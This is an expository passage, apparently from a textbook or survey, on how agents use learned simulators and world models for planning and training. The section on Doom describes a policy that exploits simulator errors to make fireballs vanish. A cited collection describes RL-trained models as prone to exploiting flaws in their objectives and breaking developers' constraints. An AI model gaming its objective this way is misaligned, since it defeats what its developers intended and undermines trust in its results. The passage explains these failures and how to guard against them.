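To train SR2AM, the researchers collected the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. A language model marked the turns where planning was necessary and added explicit plans there. SR2AM learned to imitate the result. The researchers then tested versions with parts of the design removed, on 330 questions from mathematics, science, data analysis and web search, with three attempts at each:

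| What the model learned to imitate | Tokens of reasoning per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 4,925 | 66.6% |
| A plan at every turn | 5,451 | 65.2% |
| Plans as ordinary prose | 4,602 | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek's original reasoning | 3,844 | 65.3% |

Skipping unnecessary plans reduced the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) by about 10%, but the differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. The version that imitated DeepSeek's original reasoning used fewer tokens than the full design and was nearly as accurate, so at this stage the full design offered no clear advantage.

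Reinforcement learning then raised the full design's accuracy to 72.8%, with 5,414 tokens per question. The share of turns without a plan fell only slightly, from 15.6% to 13.6%, but the share with a plan of two or more steps rose from 5.3% to 14.9%. SR2AM learned to plan further ahead, whereas Agima, in *Train an Imaginative Agent*, learned to make a second plan only after predicting that the first would fail. The configurator still requested a plan on about 86% of turns, including some in simple tasks that didn't need one. The researchers didn't test its decisions separately, so the results don't show how often they were right.

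### Agents with an optional simulator

An agent without such training may not know when to simulate. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that process images and text. The models had to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, find objects in a simulated home, control a robot arm, and solve Sokoban puzzles. The simulator was an exact copy of the current environment, so it made no prediction errors.

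Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it wasn't told about the simulator. In the second, it could either simulate or act at each turn. In the third, its instructions required it to simulate every action before taking it. The table gives the success rate over all four tasks, and the last column gives the share of episodes in which the model used the simulator at least once when it was optional.

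| Model | No simulator | Optional | Required | Used when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
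| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

When the simulator was optional, six of the nine models did worse than without it, by 4 to 8 percentage points. One did equally well, and two gained a point or two, which could be chance. When the models had to simulate, all nine did worse than without a simulator, by 9 to 25 points. The main exception was GPT-5 on the frozen lake, where success rose from 77% without the simulator to 89% when it was optional and 91% when it was required.

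Qian and colleagues also gave the models four sets of questions about images, most of them about where objects are in space. The simulator was Wan2.1, a video generator that the models could use, for example, to show a scene from another angle. Five models used it for fewer than 1% of questions, and GPT-5 never did. The two Llama models used it for more than a third, but no model's average accuracy changed by more than about one point.

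According to Qian and colleagues, the models mainly lack "foresight governance", the ability to reliably decide what to simulate, how to interpret the result, and when to stop and act. In the agent tasks, they often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. In the image questions, vague requests produced ambiguous pictures, which confused the models further. The models also tended to simulate only their first guess, and a plausible picture could make them more confident in a wrong answer. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several competing guesses and training agents by rewarding useful simulations and penalizing excessive ones.

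This diagnosis is plausible, but it is less well supported than the success rates. The researchers examined 60 cases by hand and drew up categories of reasons why simulation helped or hurt. GPT-4o then sorted all the cases, and it agreed with the researchers on the main reason in 82% of the original 60. The researchers also found GPT-4o's reasons sensible in 20 further cases, but that doesn't show they were the true reasons.

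Some of the cases may have had nothing to do with simulation. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B searched the simulated home, it used the optional simulator in only 0.3% of episodes, yet 31% of episodes ended differently than they did without it. About half of these changes were improvements. Since each model attempted each episode only once per condition, ordinary variation between runs could look like an effect of the simulator.

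Qian and colleagues also found that episodes with more simulator calls succeeded less often. The calls didn't necessarily cause the failures, since an agent has more reasons to simulate in a hard episode and more opportunities in a long one. Hamrick and colleagues' manager simulated more in harder scenes, where simulating clearly helped.

The drop when simulation was required is better evidence of harm, because the researchers changed the instructions and kept the tasks the same. But the limit of 15 turns per episode may explain part of the drop, because a simulator call seems to have used up a turn. When it had to simulate, GPT-4o-mini made about 12 calls in an average episode of 14 turns, which would have left about two turns for acting. The instructions also described the exact simulator as "predictive, not authoritative", which may have led the models to trust it too little.

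The study covered only GPT, Llama and Qwen models, and newer models may make better use of a simulator. Despite the study's results, simulation can still help. In the WebShop experiment described earlier, all seven agents did better when they simulated the final purchase, the one action they couldn't undo. The designers had decided that the agents would simulate this action. For an agent without special training, a fixed rule like that is safer than letting the model decide when to simulate.

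### Comparing the prediction with the outcome

After the agent acts, it can compare what it observes with what it predicted. If they match, it can often continue with its plan without running another simulation. SR2AM can do this because its plans include the predicted state after each step.

*A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator of Robot and Environment* (Chella and Macaluso, 2007) describes Cicerobot, a robot that guided visitors around an archaeological museum in Sicily. The controller sent a copy of each motor command to a 3D simulator of the robot and the museum. The simulator generated the image the camera should see next, and a comparator measured how much the real image differed from it.

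The robot used the difference to work out where it was. The simulator kept a set of possible positions and generated the expected image for each. It discarded the positions whose images matched the real photograph poorly, moved the rest according to the next command, and repeated the process until the remaining positions converged. The controller then used the corrected position to adjust the robot's movements. The comparator used only long vertical edges, such as those of doorways, which excluded many irrelevant differences between a real photograph and a generated one.

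Chella and Macaluso compared Cicerobot with a robot that estimated its position only from its own movements. The two robots' paths soon diverged. Chella and Macaluso report that Cicerobot moved more precisely, but they measured the distance between the two paths, not how far each was from the intended route.

Cicerobot corrected its position and left its model of the museum alone. That is right if the agent has misjudged the starting state, but a mismatch can have other causes, which call for different responses:

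| Mismatch | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't affect the plan | Irrelevant detail | Continue |
| Within the range the simulator predicted | Chance | Replan from the real percept |
| Outside that range | Wrong starting state, outside event or simulator error | Look again, and stop relying on similar predictions until the cause is clear |
| Keeps recurring after the same action | Simulator error | Correct or retrain the simulator |

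In the slippery version of the puzzle room, *right* moves the robot only 70% of the time. If the robot stays put once, the simulator may still be correct, and the agent only has to replan. If it stays put five times in a row, the agent should suspect the simulator, because the chance of that happening is only 0.2% if the simulator is correct. An agent that acts thousands of times needs a stricter threshold, since it will occasionally see such a run by chance.

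The comparisons also improve the estimates used in the value-of-simulation rule. Each time an approved action goes wrong, the agent learns that its simulator catches fewer dangers than it had assumed. It doesn't learn about false alarms this way, because it doesn't carry out the actions it rejects. To find false alarms, it can deliberately try some rejected actions, but only if it can undo the results.

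Even when the predicted reply matches the real one, the simulator may have predicted the wrong state, as the *EnvSimBench* results showed. The agent should therefore compare the predicted state with the real one too, wherever it can read it.

When an action is irreversible, a mismatch between the simulator's prediction and the real percept comes too late to help. If the simulator puts the east wall of the puzzle room one column too far east, a robot that pushes the box without checking will discover the error only when the box is stuck. The robot can instead first walk along row 3 to column 4 and try to step right. The simulator predicts that it will reach column 5, but the real percept shows it still in column 4. This test takes a few moves, which the robot can undo, and doesn't move the box.

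## Learning from simulated experience and limiting simulator errors

An agent that simulates only to choose its next action discards the rollouts afterward, so it must simulate again when the same situation recurs. Background planning avoids this repetition by training the policy on simulated steps. However, a wrong prediction used in training can affect every later decision of the same kind, rather than only the next action.

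### One real step and two simulated ones

Sutton's Dyna agents use each real step twice. They update their policy from it directly, and they also use it to improve a model of the world, which then supplies simulated steps for more updates. A simple Dyna agent stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the total discounted reward that will follow. Its policy is to take the action with the highest Q. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent corrects its estimate:

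Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[ r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The brackets contain the reward r plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference is added to the old estimate.

Suppose that α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and every Q starts at 0. The robot in the box puzzle has just solved it for the first time, by luck, with *right, up, right, down*. Only the last move earned a reward, so only that move changes an estimate. The agent then replays two earlier moves from its model. The box is at (3,2) before each of them:

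| Source of the step | Robot | Move | Calculation | New Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | (3,3) | down | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| Model | (2,3) | right | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Model | (2,2) | up | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225 | 0.101 |

Without the model, the robot would have had to solve the puzzle twice more for the same rule to carry the value back that far. An agent that replays steps at random wastes some updates because the order matters. If the robot had replayed *up* before *right*, the estimate for *up* would have stayed at 0.

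A model that only plays back remembered steps makes no mistakes in this puzzle, but it can't predict moves the robot has never tried. A model that generalizes can predict them, but the same value updates then spread its errors. Suppose the model learned from rooms with the target at the far end of the row, so it predicts a reward of 1 for a second push to the right. A single replay gives that push a value of 0.5, about five times the value of *up*, so the policy now traps the box. Pushing the real box lowers the estimate only to 0.25. If nothing corrects the model, the next replay raises it to 0.625.

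Simulation at decision time can also still be useful after a policy has been trained. *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (2025), from a team at the Astera Institute, trained an agent on small grid worlds that never combined zombies, zombie-killing "angels" and a block that could break down doors. In the test, all three appeared together, and the best plan was to use the block to free the angels. The agent made three simulated attempts before a real one. As training went on, its results got worse on the first simulated attempt but better on the real one, so the agent was relying on simulation for what its policy didn't contain. Its score still levelled off well below the best possible.

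### Training inside latent rollouts

The Dreamer agents train a policy in the same spirit as Dyna, but their rollouts consist of latent states and last for many steps. Besides the simulator, they have an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates the total reward to expect from a state. Training alternates between improving the simulator on recordings and improving the actor and critic as follows:

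1. Encode recorded percepts as latent states.
2. From these states, let the actor choose actions while the simulator predicts the next states and rewards.
3. Calculate a return, meaning a total discounted reward, for each simulated state.
4. Move the critic's estimates towards those returns, and make the actor more likely to choose actions that lead to high ones.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for the return, working backwards from the end of the rollout:

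V^λ_t = r̂_t + γ·[ (1 − λ)·V(z_{t+1}) + λ·V^λ_{t+1} ]

Here r̂_t is the predicted reward, V(z_{t+1}) is the critic's estimate for the next state, and V^λ_{t+1} is the return calculated from the rest of the rollout. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets. Suppose the predicted reward is 0, γ is 0.9, the critic's estimate is 0.4, and the rest of the rollout gives 0.8. The return is then 0.70 if λ is 0.95 and 0.54 if λ is 0.5. A high λ makes training more sensitive to errors late in the rollout, while a low λ makes it more sensitive to errors in the critic.

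The simulator can be a recurrent network, as in DreamerV3. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes versions that instead use a transformer or a structured state-space model to carry information forward through time.

Minecraft became the best-known test of this approach. To obtain a diamond, a player has to gather materials and make a series of tools, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds from scratch, without human recordings or a planned series of lessons. Every trained DreamerV3 agent found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. Several strong competitors got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

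DreamerV3 kept playing the real game, so it could discover and correct errors in its simulator. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, could not do this because it learned only from a fixed set of recordings. Learning without acting in the real world is useful for robots, because a half-trained robot can do damage. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict video, mostly without information about the players' actions, then to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally to improve its policy inside the simulator. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and it used a hundredth as much data as an earlier agent from OpenAI. Hafner et al. do not claim that it obtained diamonds reliably.

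Three features of Dreamer 4 limit the harm from an imperfect simulator. Each rollout starts from a recorded situation. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the policy trained to imitate the players, and therefore close to behaviour in the simulator's training data. The part that predicts the future has no access to the agent's current task, because it might otherwise learn from the recordings that players who want wood usually get it, and predict that the agent will get wood regardless of its actions.

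Researchers have since applied the approach more widely. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) trains an actor and critic in a different type of simulator for an Atari boxing game, starting from a policy that imitates recordings. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey that still uses Dreamer 4 as its Minecraft example, describes similar training for robots. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), researchers trained robot policies inside one simulator, using a small network that detected from the latent state whether the task was done, but they decided that a second simulator, A2World, was too inaccurate to optimize a policy in.

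### Language agents trained in simulated environments

For a language-model agent, the simulated environment can be another language model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes two such simulators, trained on more than 10 million records of agents using search engines, command lines, phones and other software. The developers used the larger one to train agents with 35 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, then tested the agents in real environments:

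| Test | Before | Plain simulation | Simulation with control instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval (everyday computer work) | 65.4 | 69.7 | – |
| QwenClawBench (everyday computer work) | 47.9 | 55.0 | – |
| Tool Decathlon (32 applications) | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark (127 tasks with software tools) | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |

For the first two tests, the developers expanded a small set of real work sessions into 4,000 simulated environments. When an ordinary Qwen model served as the simulator instead, the Claw-Eval score rose only to 66.7 and the QwenClawBench score didn't improve, so the quality of the simulator mattered.

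Plain simulation helped little on the tool tasks, with a gain of only about four tasks on MCPMark. The developers then gave the simulator control instructions, which specified how it should respond at each turn and what the tools and environment should look like at the end. The instructions also made it deliberately return errors or incomplete results. The developers attribute plain simulation's poor results to a lack of grounding, meaning the simulator had too little information about what the environment contained. That is plausible, but the instructions added both grounding and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

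To train search agents, the simulator generated fictional worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows. One might be set in 2029, with a ranking of smartphones that don't exist. The agent couldn't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it had to search. The simulated search results also left out the full answer, so the agent had to open pages to find it. On WideSearch, a test in which agents fill in tables from the real web, the 35-billion-parameter agent's score for individual cells rose from 34.0 to 50.3. A much larger agent improved from 70.1 to 74.0.

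An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same 60 training steps. Training in simulation may have worked better because it was more demanding. The agent trained in simulation went from opening 2.5 pages per task to about 4, while the agent trained with the live engine dropped to 1.5 because real search results often contained enough of the answer. These figures, which come from the developers themselves, show that agents can learn useful habits from invented search results, but not that training in a simulator is generally better than training in the real environment.

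A program can also replace the language model as the simulator. *Agent World Model* generated 1,000 environments as code backed by databases, and these environments change state more reliably and consistently than a language model does. The drawback is that the code has to exist before the agent can train, while a language model can generate a response to almost any action as it comes up.

The agent can also learn to predict. The Qwen developers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how environments respond, without letting it use tools, and its scores improved on all seven agent tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, its score rose from 33 to 40, and the share of its explicit predictions that came true rose from 70% to 78%. The comparison was with the same model before the extra training, so some of the gain may come from more practice in reasoning.

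In *Dyna-Mind*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained agents to write simulations into their reasoning. To create the training examples, they ran many possible continuations in the real environment, not in a learned model, and used a language model to condense the whole search tree into one piece of reasoning that compared plans and chose one. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then learned to write such reasoning without the search.

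In a second stage, the agent wrote a plan, the environment executed it, and the agent revised its reasoning after seeing the real results. Training rewarded revisions that led to success. Yu and colleagues compared this with GRPO, a standard method that has an agent attempt a task several times and reinforces the better attempts:

| Training of the small model | Sokoban | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
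|---|---|---|
| Imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 64.8% | 56.8% |
| Imitate reasoning built from real search trees | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| Search trees, then GRPO | 73.1% | 87.0% |
| Search trees, then revision with real results | 77.1% | 90.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 could already predict Sokoban well, so real search trees gave no advantage there. The search trees helped a great deal in ALFWorld, where its predictions were poor. On AndroidWorld, where agents operate a phone, a larger model reached 27.8% with GRPO and 31.8% with revision.

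Yu and colleagues attribute these gains to better simulation, but most of the improvement came with almost no increase in prediction accuracy. On familiar types of ALFWorld task, GRPO raised success from 79% to 87%, while the score for the accuracy of the agent's predictions rose only from 0.37 to 0.38. Revision raised that score to 0.43 and success to 92.5%, so better predictions may account for the last few points. The method requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which rules out most work in the physical world. A follow-up by the same group, *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), rewards an agent directly when the next state it predicts resembles the real one.

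### The policy that prevented fireballs

When training rewards whatever succeeds in a simulator, the policy can come to depend on the simulator's mistakes. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives the classic example of this simulator exploitation. It used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player, who can only dodge. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 over 100 games counted as solving the scenario.

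Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the player's action and the network's memory of the game. The policy was a simple formula with 1,088 adjustable numbers. An evolutionary search adjusted these numbers to make the player survive longer in the learned game, without using the real one.

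In early experiments, the policy found a way to move that stopped the monsters from ever shooting in some of the simulated games. If a fireball began to form, the player moved in a way that made it vanish, which is impossible in real Doom. The simulator had learned from random play, so it was unreliable when the player moved in unusual ways. The search rewarded any movement that produced a favourable error. The policy also received the simulator's internal memory, which gave it more ways to influence the predictions.

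To make this harder, Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness. Their simulator predicted a range of possible next frames and picked one, and a setting called the *temperature* controlled how often it picked less likely ones. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games. The table gives average scores and standard deviations:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
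|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy's simulated score was nearly perfect, but in the real game it did no better than random play. With so little randomness, the simulator never switched from "no fireball" to "fireball", whatever the player did, so the policy had nothing to dodge and learned nothing useful. This was a different failure from the vanishing fireballs. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the policy scored higher in the real game than in the simulated one. It also beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820.

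The networks were tiny by current standards, but the problem persists in larger ones. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their designers. It describes models trained by reinforcement learning as exceptionally prone to exploiting flaws in their objectives and breaking their developers' constraints.

### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

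A planner can exploit its simulator's errors without any training, just by comparing many plans. Suppose every plan is worth 0, and the simulator's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is then entirely error, and the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate.

Let Φ(x) be the probability that one error is below x. The largest of n errors is below x only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(x)^n. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest error, and multiplying by x and integrating gives its average:

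E[largest of n errors] = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ is the density of a single error, the usual bell curve. Numerical integration gives:

| Plans compared | Average apparent value of the winner | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

The simulator's errors average zero over all the plans, but choosing the plan with the highest estimate favors plans whose value was overestimated. A Dyna update has the same bias because it uses the highest Q-value among the next actions. If four actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 1.03, and the update passes this overestimate back to earlier states.

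The plan that scores best in a simulator can still be a good choice even if the simulator overrates it. Suppose that the plans' real values and the simulator's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 100 plans then appears to be worth 3.55 on average but is really worth half of that, 1.77. A perfect simulator would have found a plan worth 2.51, and a random choice would have been worth 0. Simulating therefore improves the choice, but the planner should lower its estimate of the chosen plan's value.

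That conclusion depends on the errors being equally large for all plans. Suppose instead that the simulator is accurate except for one worthless plan in every 1,000, which it rates above every good plan. A planner that compares ten plans will encounter such a plan about 1% of the time, and one that compares 1,000 will encounter one 63% of the time, so simulating more plans makes the agent worse. The Doom simulator was more like this, with large errors in unusual situations. A search that improves its candidates, like the cross-entropy method or the evolutionary search in Doom, will find such errors sooner than random sampling because it moves towards whatever scores well.

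### Guards against exploitation and what they cost

Starting short rollouts from real states gives errors less time to accumulate. If the simulator has a 0.99 chance of getting each step right and never recovers from mistakes, about 78% of the states in a 50-step rollout are correct on average. Ten five-step rollouts, each from a different real state, use the same amount of simulation, but about 97% of their states are correct. However, the agent has to rely more on its critic to estimate rewards beyond the end of each short rollout. Replacing simulator errors with critic errors helps only if the critic is more accurate. Short rollouts also stay close to situations the agent has already reached, so the agent is less likely to discover a very different strategy.

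An *ensemble* is a set of simulators, usually trained on the same data from different random starting points. Averaging their predictions cancels some of their errors. If five simulators have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.45. The best-looking of 100 worthless plans would then appear to be worth 1.12, instead of 2.51 with a single simulator. If shared training data gives the errors a correlation of 0.5, that plan would appear to be worth 1.94, and if the errors are identical, 2.51. An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computing, unless the simulators share most of their parts, which makes their errors more alike.

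The agent can also treat disagreement within the ensemble as a warning and subtract a penalty for it:

score = average predicted value − c · standard deviation of the predictions

If three of five simulators give a plan a value of 1 and the other two give it 0, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Subtracting c times the standard deviation from the average, with c set to 1, gives the plan a score of 0.11, so the agent prefers a plan that all five simulators value at 0.55. This penalty steers the agent away from situations that the simulators haven't learned about, but it also makes the agent avoid good, unfamiliar plans, so it never collects the data that would settle the disagreement. Agents that need to explore therefore often add a bonus for disagreement instead. The designer also has to choose c, and a value that stops the agent from exploiting simulator errors in one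 task may make it too cautious to act in another.

Added randomness works when a policy depends on a precise sequence of favourable errors, because random changes interrupt the sequence. In Doom, it also made the simulation less realistic. When Ha and Schmidhuber raised the temperature from 1.15 to 1.30, the score in the real game fell by almost a third because the simulated game had become too hard to learn from. Only tests in the real game showed which temperature was best. Randomness also doesn't correct consistent errors. If the simulator always puts the east wall of the puzzle room one column too far east, the wall will still be in the wrong place after some slipping is added to the robot's movements.

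Fresh real data can correct such errors. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a cycle for harder tasks: run the policy in the real world, retrain the simulator on what happened, improve the policy in the new simulator, and repeat. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes a robot system, World-VLA-Loop, that does this because a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. If a policy relies on fireballs vanishing, running it in the real game will produce recordings of fireballs that don't vanish, which is the evidence the simulator lacks. However, the agent has to actually fail to record the failure, which is acceptable in a game, expensive for a robot and unacceptable for some irreversible actions.

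### Rejecting impossible states

Some predictions describe something that can't happen. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) divide these into two groups in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*. Some states can't exist, such as one with the robot and the box on the same square. Others can exist but can't be reached from the agent's current state. In the box puzzle, the box can be in column 3, but not after it has been against the east wall. The second group is easier to miss because such a state looks normal on its own.

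Zhao and colleagues add an evaluator that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a proposed state. It learns from the agent's experience by treating the number of steps as zero if the agent has arrived, infinite if the episode has ended without arrival, and otherwise one more than the number from the next state. For an unreachable state, the estimate keeps growing. The evaluator outputs a probability for each number of steps, so the same network can evaluate both the next state and a distant subgoal. If a Dyna agent's simulator proposes a next state that has almost no chance of being one step away, the agent rejects it and skips the update.

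The evaluator could have the same weakness as the simulator. If it trains only on states that the agent has reached, it has no examples of impossible states and may rate them as reachable. Zhao and colleagues therefore also train it on states that the simulator proposes and on states from other episodes. They tested this in small grid worlds where they could calculate which states were reachable. In one, the agent has to find a sword and a shield before it meets a monster. It can't put either down, so once it has the sword, it can't reach any state without it. They report fewer plans based on impossible states and better performance for several kinds of agent.

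This requires training another network and uses computation on proposals that the agent rejects. The evaluator can also wrongly reject a reachable state, which may lead the agent to choose a riskier alternative. And it can't detect a wrong prediction that is physically possible. In the slippery version of the puzzle room, a simulator that always predicts a successful move to the right overestimates the chance of success, but the evaluator accepts the prediction because the predicted square is one step away.

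### When every model makes the same mistake

Disagreement is an attractive warning signal because the agent can compute it without observing a real outcome. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reports a case where disagreement gave no warning. The agent drove a car in CARLA, a driving simulator that served as its real world. Its internal simulator was a recurrent state-space model like Dreamer's, trained on 96,000 frames of expert driving. The agent planned 12 to 15 steps ahead with a version of the cross-entropy method.

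Kwon and colleagues trained a small network, called a *probe*, to tell from the latent state whether an obstacle was ahead. They applied it to 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, and measured its AUC, the chance that the probe gives a random obstacle case a higher score than a random clear one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Latent state | AUC of the obstacle probe |
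|---|---|
| Updated with the real image | 0.85 |
| After 1 simulated step | 0.79 |
| After 5 simulated steps | 0.77 |
| After 10 simulated steps | 0.74 |
| After 15 simulated steps | 0.71 |

The agent could detect the obstacle when it looked at the road, but the information faded as it simulated driving on. The simulator included an ensemble of five parts, each trained to predict the next state, which should have disagreed more near obstacles if they were unsure what happened there. All five lost the obstacle in much the same way, and their disagreement was almost no better than chance at telling obstacle cases from clear ones, with an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after fifteen.

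When the planner received the obstacles' true coordinates, the car avoided all 28 obstacles. After the researchers removed the coordinates and the steering aids that depended on them, the car avoided none of the nine obstacles in a test on one route, although it otherwise kept to its lane well. Training the simulator to represent obstacles more clearly didn't help, because it made them clearer in states updated with real images, while the planner compared simulated states.

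Kwon and colleagues tested one trained model on three routes with stationary obstacles, and they call the work a case study. The probe was trained on states updated with real images, so it may have worked less well on simulated states for reasons other than lost information. They reply that such a mismatch should cause a single drop at the first step, whereas the AUC kept falling. This gives their explanation some support, but a mismatch could also grow with each step, and only a probe trained on simulated states would show which explanation is right. The five predictors also shared the rest of the network, so five separate simulators might have disagreed more. The planner used disagreement as a bonus for exploring, so the experiment didn't test a penalty directly. A penalty would hardly have helped, though, because it can't favour clear roads over blocked ones if disagreement is the same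 on both.

High disagreement among the simulators in an ensemble is a good reason to distrust a rollout, but agreement is only weak evidence that it is accurate, because the simulators may all have learned from data with the same gap. Expert driving data, for example, contains few collisions. A designer who relies on an ensemble should check, on recordings with known outcomes, whether disagreement rises where the predictions are wrong. The designer can also list the facts a plan depends on, such as a car in the road or a box against a wall, and measure how many steps each one remains in the simulation. If the car disappears after five steps, a fifteen-step rollout can't show that the road is clear.

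## Marking simulated inputs as not real

Even a perfect simulator can mislead an agent that loses track of which inputs are simulated. For example, "The box is on the target" may correctly predict the end of a plan but be false as a report of where the box is now. Marking simulated inputs, either by labeling them or by keeping them separate from real ones, lets the agent tell predictions from reports.

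### What a source mark must secure

Suppose that the robot in the box puzzle is at (1,2), the box is at (2,2), and the agent is trying out plans in its simulator. The source mark has to guarantee the following:

- Simulated actions don't run in the world. While the agent simulates *right, right*, the robot's motors must stay off, because a real second push would trap the box.
- Simulated percepts don't enter the agent's beliefs or memory as facts. That rollout ends with the box at (4,2). If the agent stored this as the box's position, it would give up on a puzzle it can still solve.
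- Simulated success doesn't count as the task done. The rollout of *right, up, right, down* ends with the box on the target and a reward of 1, but the real robot hasn't moved yet.

An agent that erased every rollout would meet all these requirements, but it would gain nothing from simulating. A useful agent has to discard the simulated room but keep what it learned there, for example that the second push is fatal. Otherwise the planner may go on proposing *right, right*.

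The agent should also record the conditions for its conclusion: moving right is fatal when the robot is at (2,2) and the box is at (3,2). Pushing the box right isn't always fatal, since the only four-move solution begins with a push to the right. The agent should also record that the conclusion came from a simulation. Then, if the simulator turns out to have the east wall in the wrong place, the agent can find the conclusions that depended on the wall's position and check them again.

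Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a similar arrangement to explain how people pretend. *Imagination Is Where the Action Is* (Van Leeuwen, 2011) describes their theory as putting imagined events in a "Possible World Box", separate from beliefs. In their theory, the box affects behaviour only by producing conditional beliefs such as "if this were so, that would follow". A pretender who kept those beliefs would act the same way without the imagined scene. A planning agent needs this property.

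Van Leeuwen rejects the theory as an account of pretence. He watched two actors in a pretend duel climb onto imaginary pterodactyls and joust, although nobody believes "if I were in a duel, I would mount a pterodactyl". Planning avoids this problem because the agent's own action is part of the condition. "If I push right from here, the box will be stuck" predicts the result of an action but doesn't determine whether the agent will choose it.

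### Six designs

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channel | Simulated inputs enter through their own part of the network | That part has to learn to interpret them |
| Field on each step | The log records "world" or "simulator" beside every step | It has no effect on software that ignores the field |
| Copied state with rollback | The agent simulates on a copy, then returns to the original | Rollback also deletes the conclusions, unless the agent saves them elsewhere |
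| Separate stores | Real and simulated experience go into different memories | It doesn't stop a simulated action from running in the world |
| Role labels | Markers in a language model's context show where each piece of text came from | The model has to learn to respect them |
| No mark | Real and simulated inputs follow the same path | The agent can't separate them later |

The Imagination-Augmented Agent described earlier processes predicted images with one network and the real image with another, so the two can't be confused at the input. However, the network that handles predictions can't use what the other one has learned about real images.

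A simpler method, used by Qian and colleagues, is to add a field that records whether each step ran in the world or the simulator. The agent can then keep all the steps in a single log, in order. But the field is easy to lose when a program shortens the log. If the shortened version reads "moved right twice, box at (4,2)", the prediction looks like a fact.

Rollback works for anything a computer can copy. For example, a coding agent can run a command in a duplicate folder, read the result and delete the duplicate. However, deleting the folder doesn't undo effects outside it, such as an email the command sent. Storing simulated and real data separately matters most when the agent retrains its simulator, which would otherwise learn from its own predictions.

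A language model receives its whole context as one sequence, which special markers divide into roles such as the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the results of tools. A developer can add a role for simulated results, but the marker is only another piece of input, and the model may still rely on a simulated result when it decides whether a job is finished. The same problem can arise in a model such as Agima, in which one network both proposes moves and generates the predicted images.

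Some parts of an agent can work without marks on simulated inputs. Dyna uses the same update rule for real and simulated steps, which is safe for the robot as long as the rule only adjusts values and never sends a command. But if the simulator proves wrong, the agent can't remove the effect of the simulated steps from values that real steps have also changed.

### An agent that alternates between simulated and real steps

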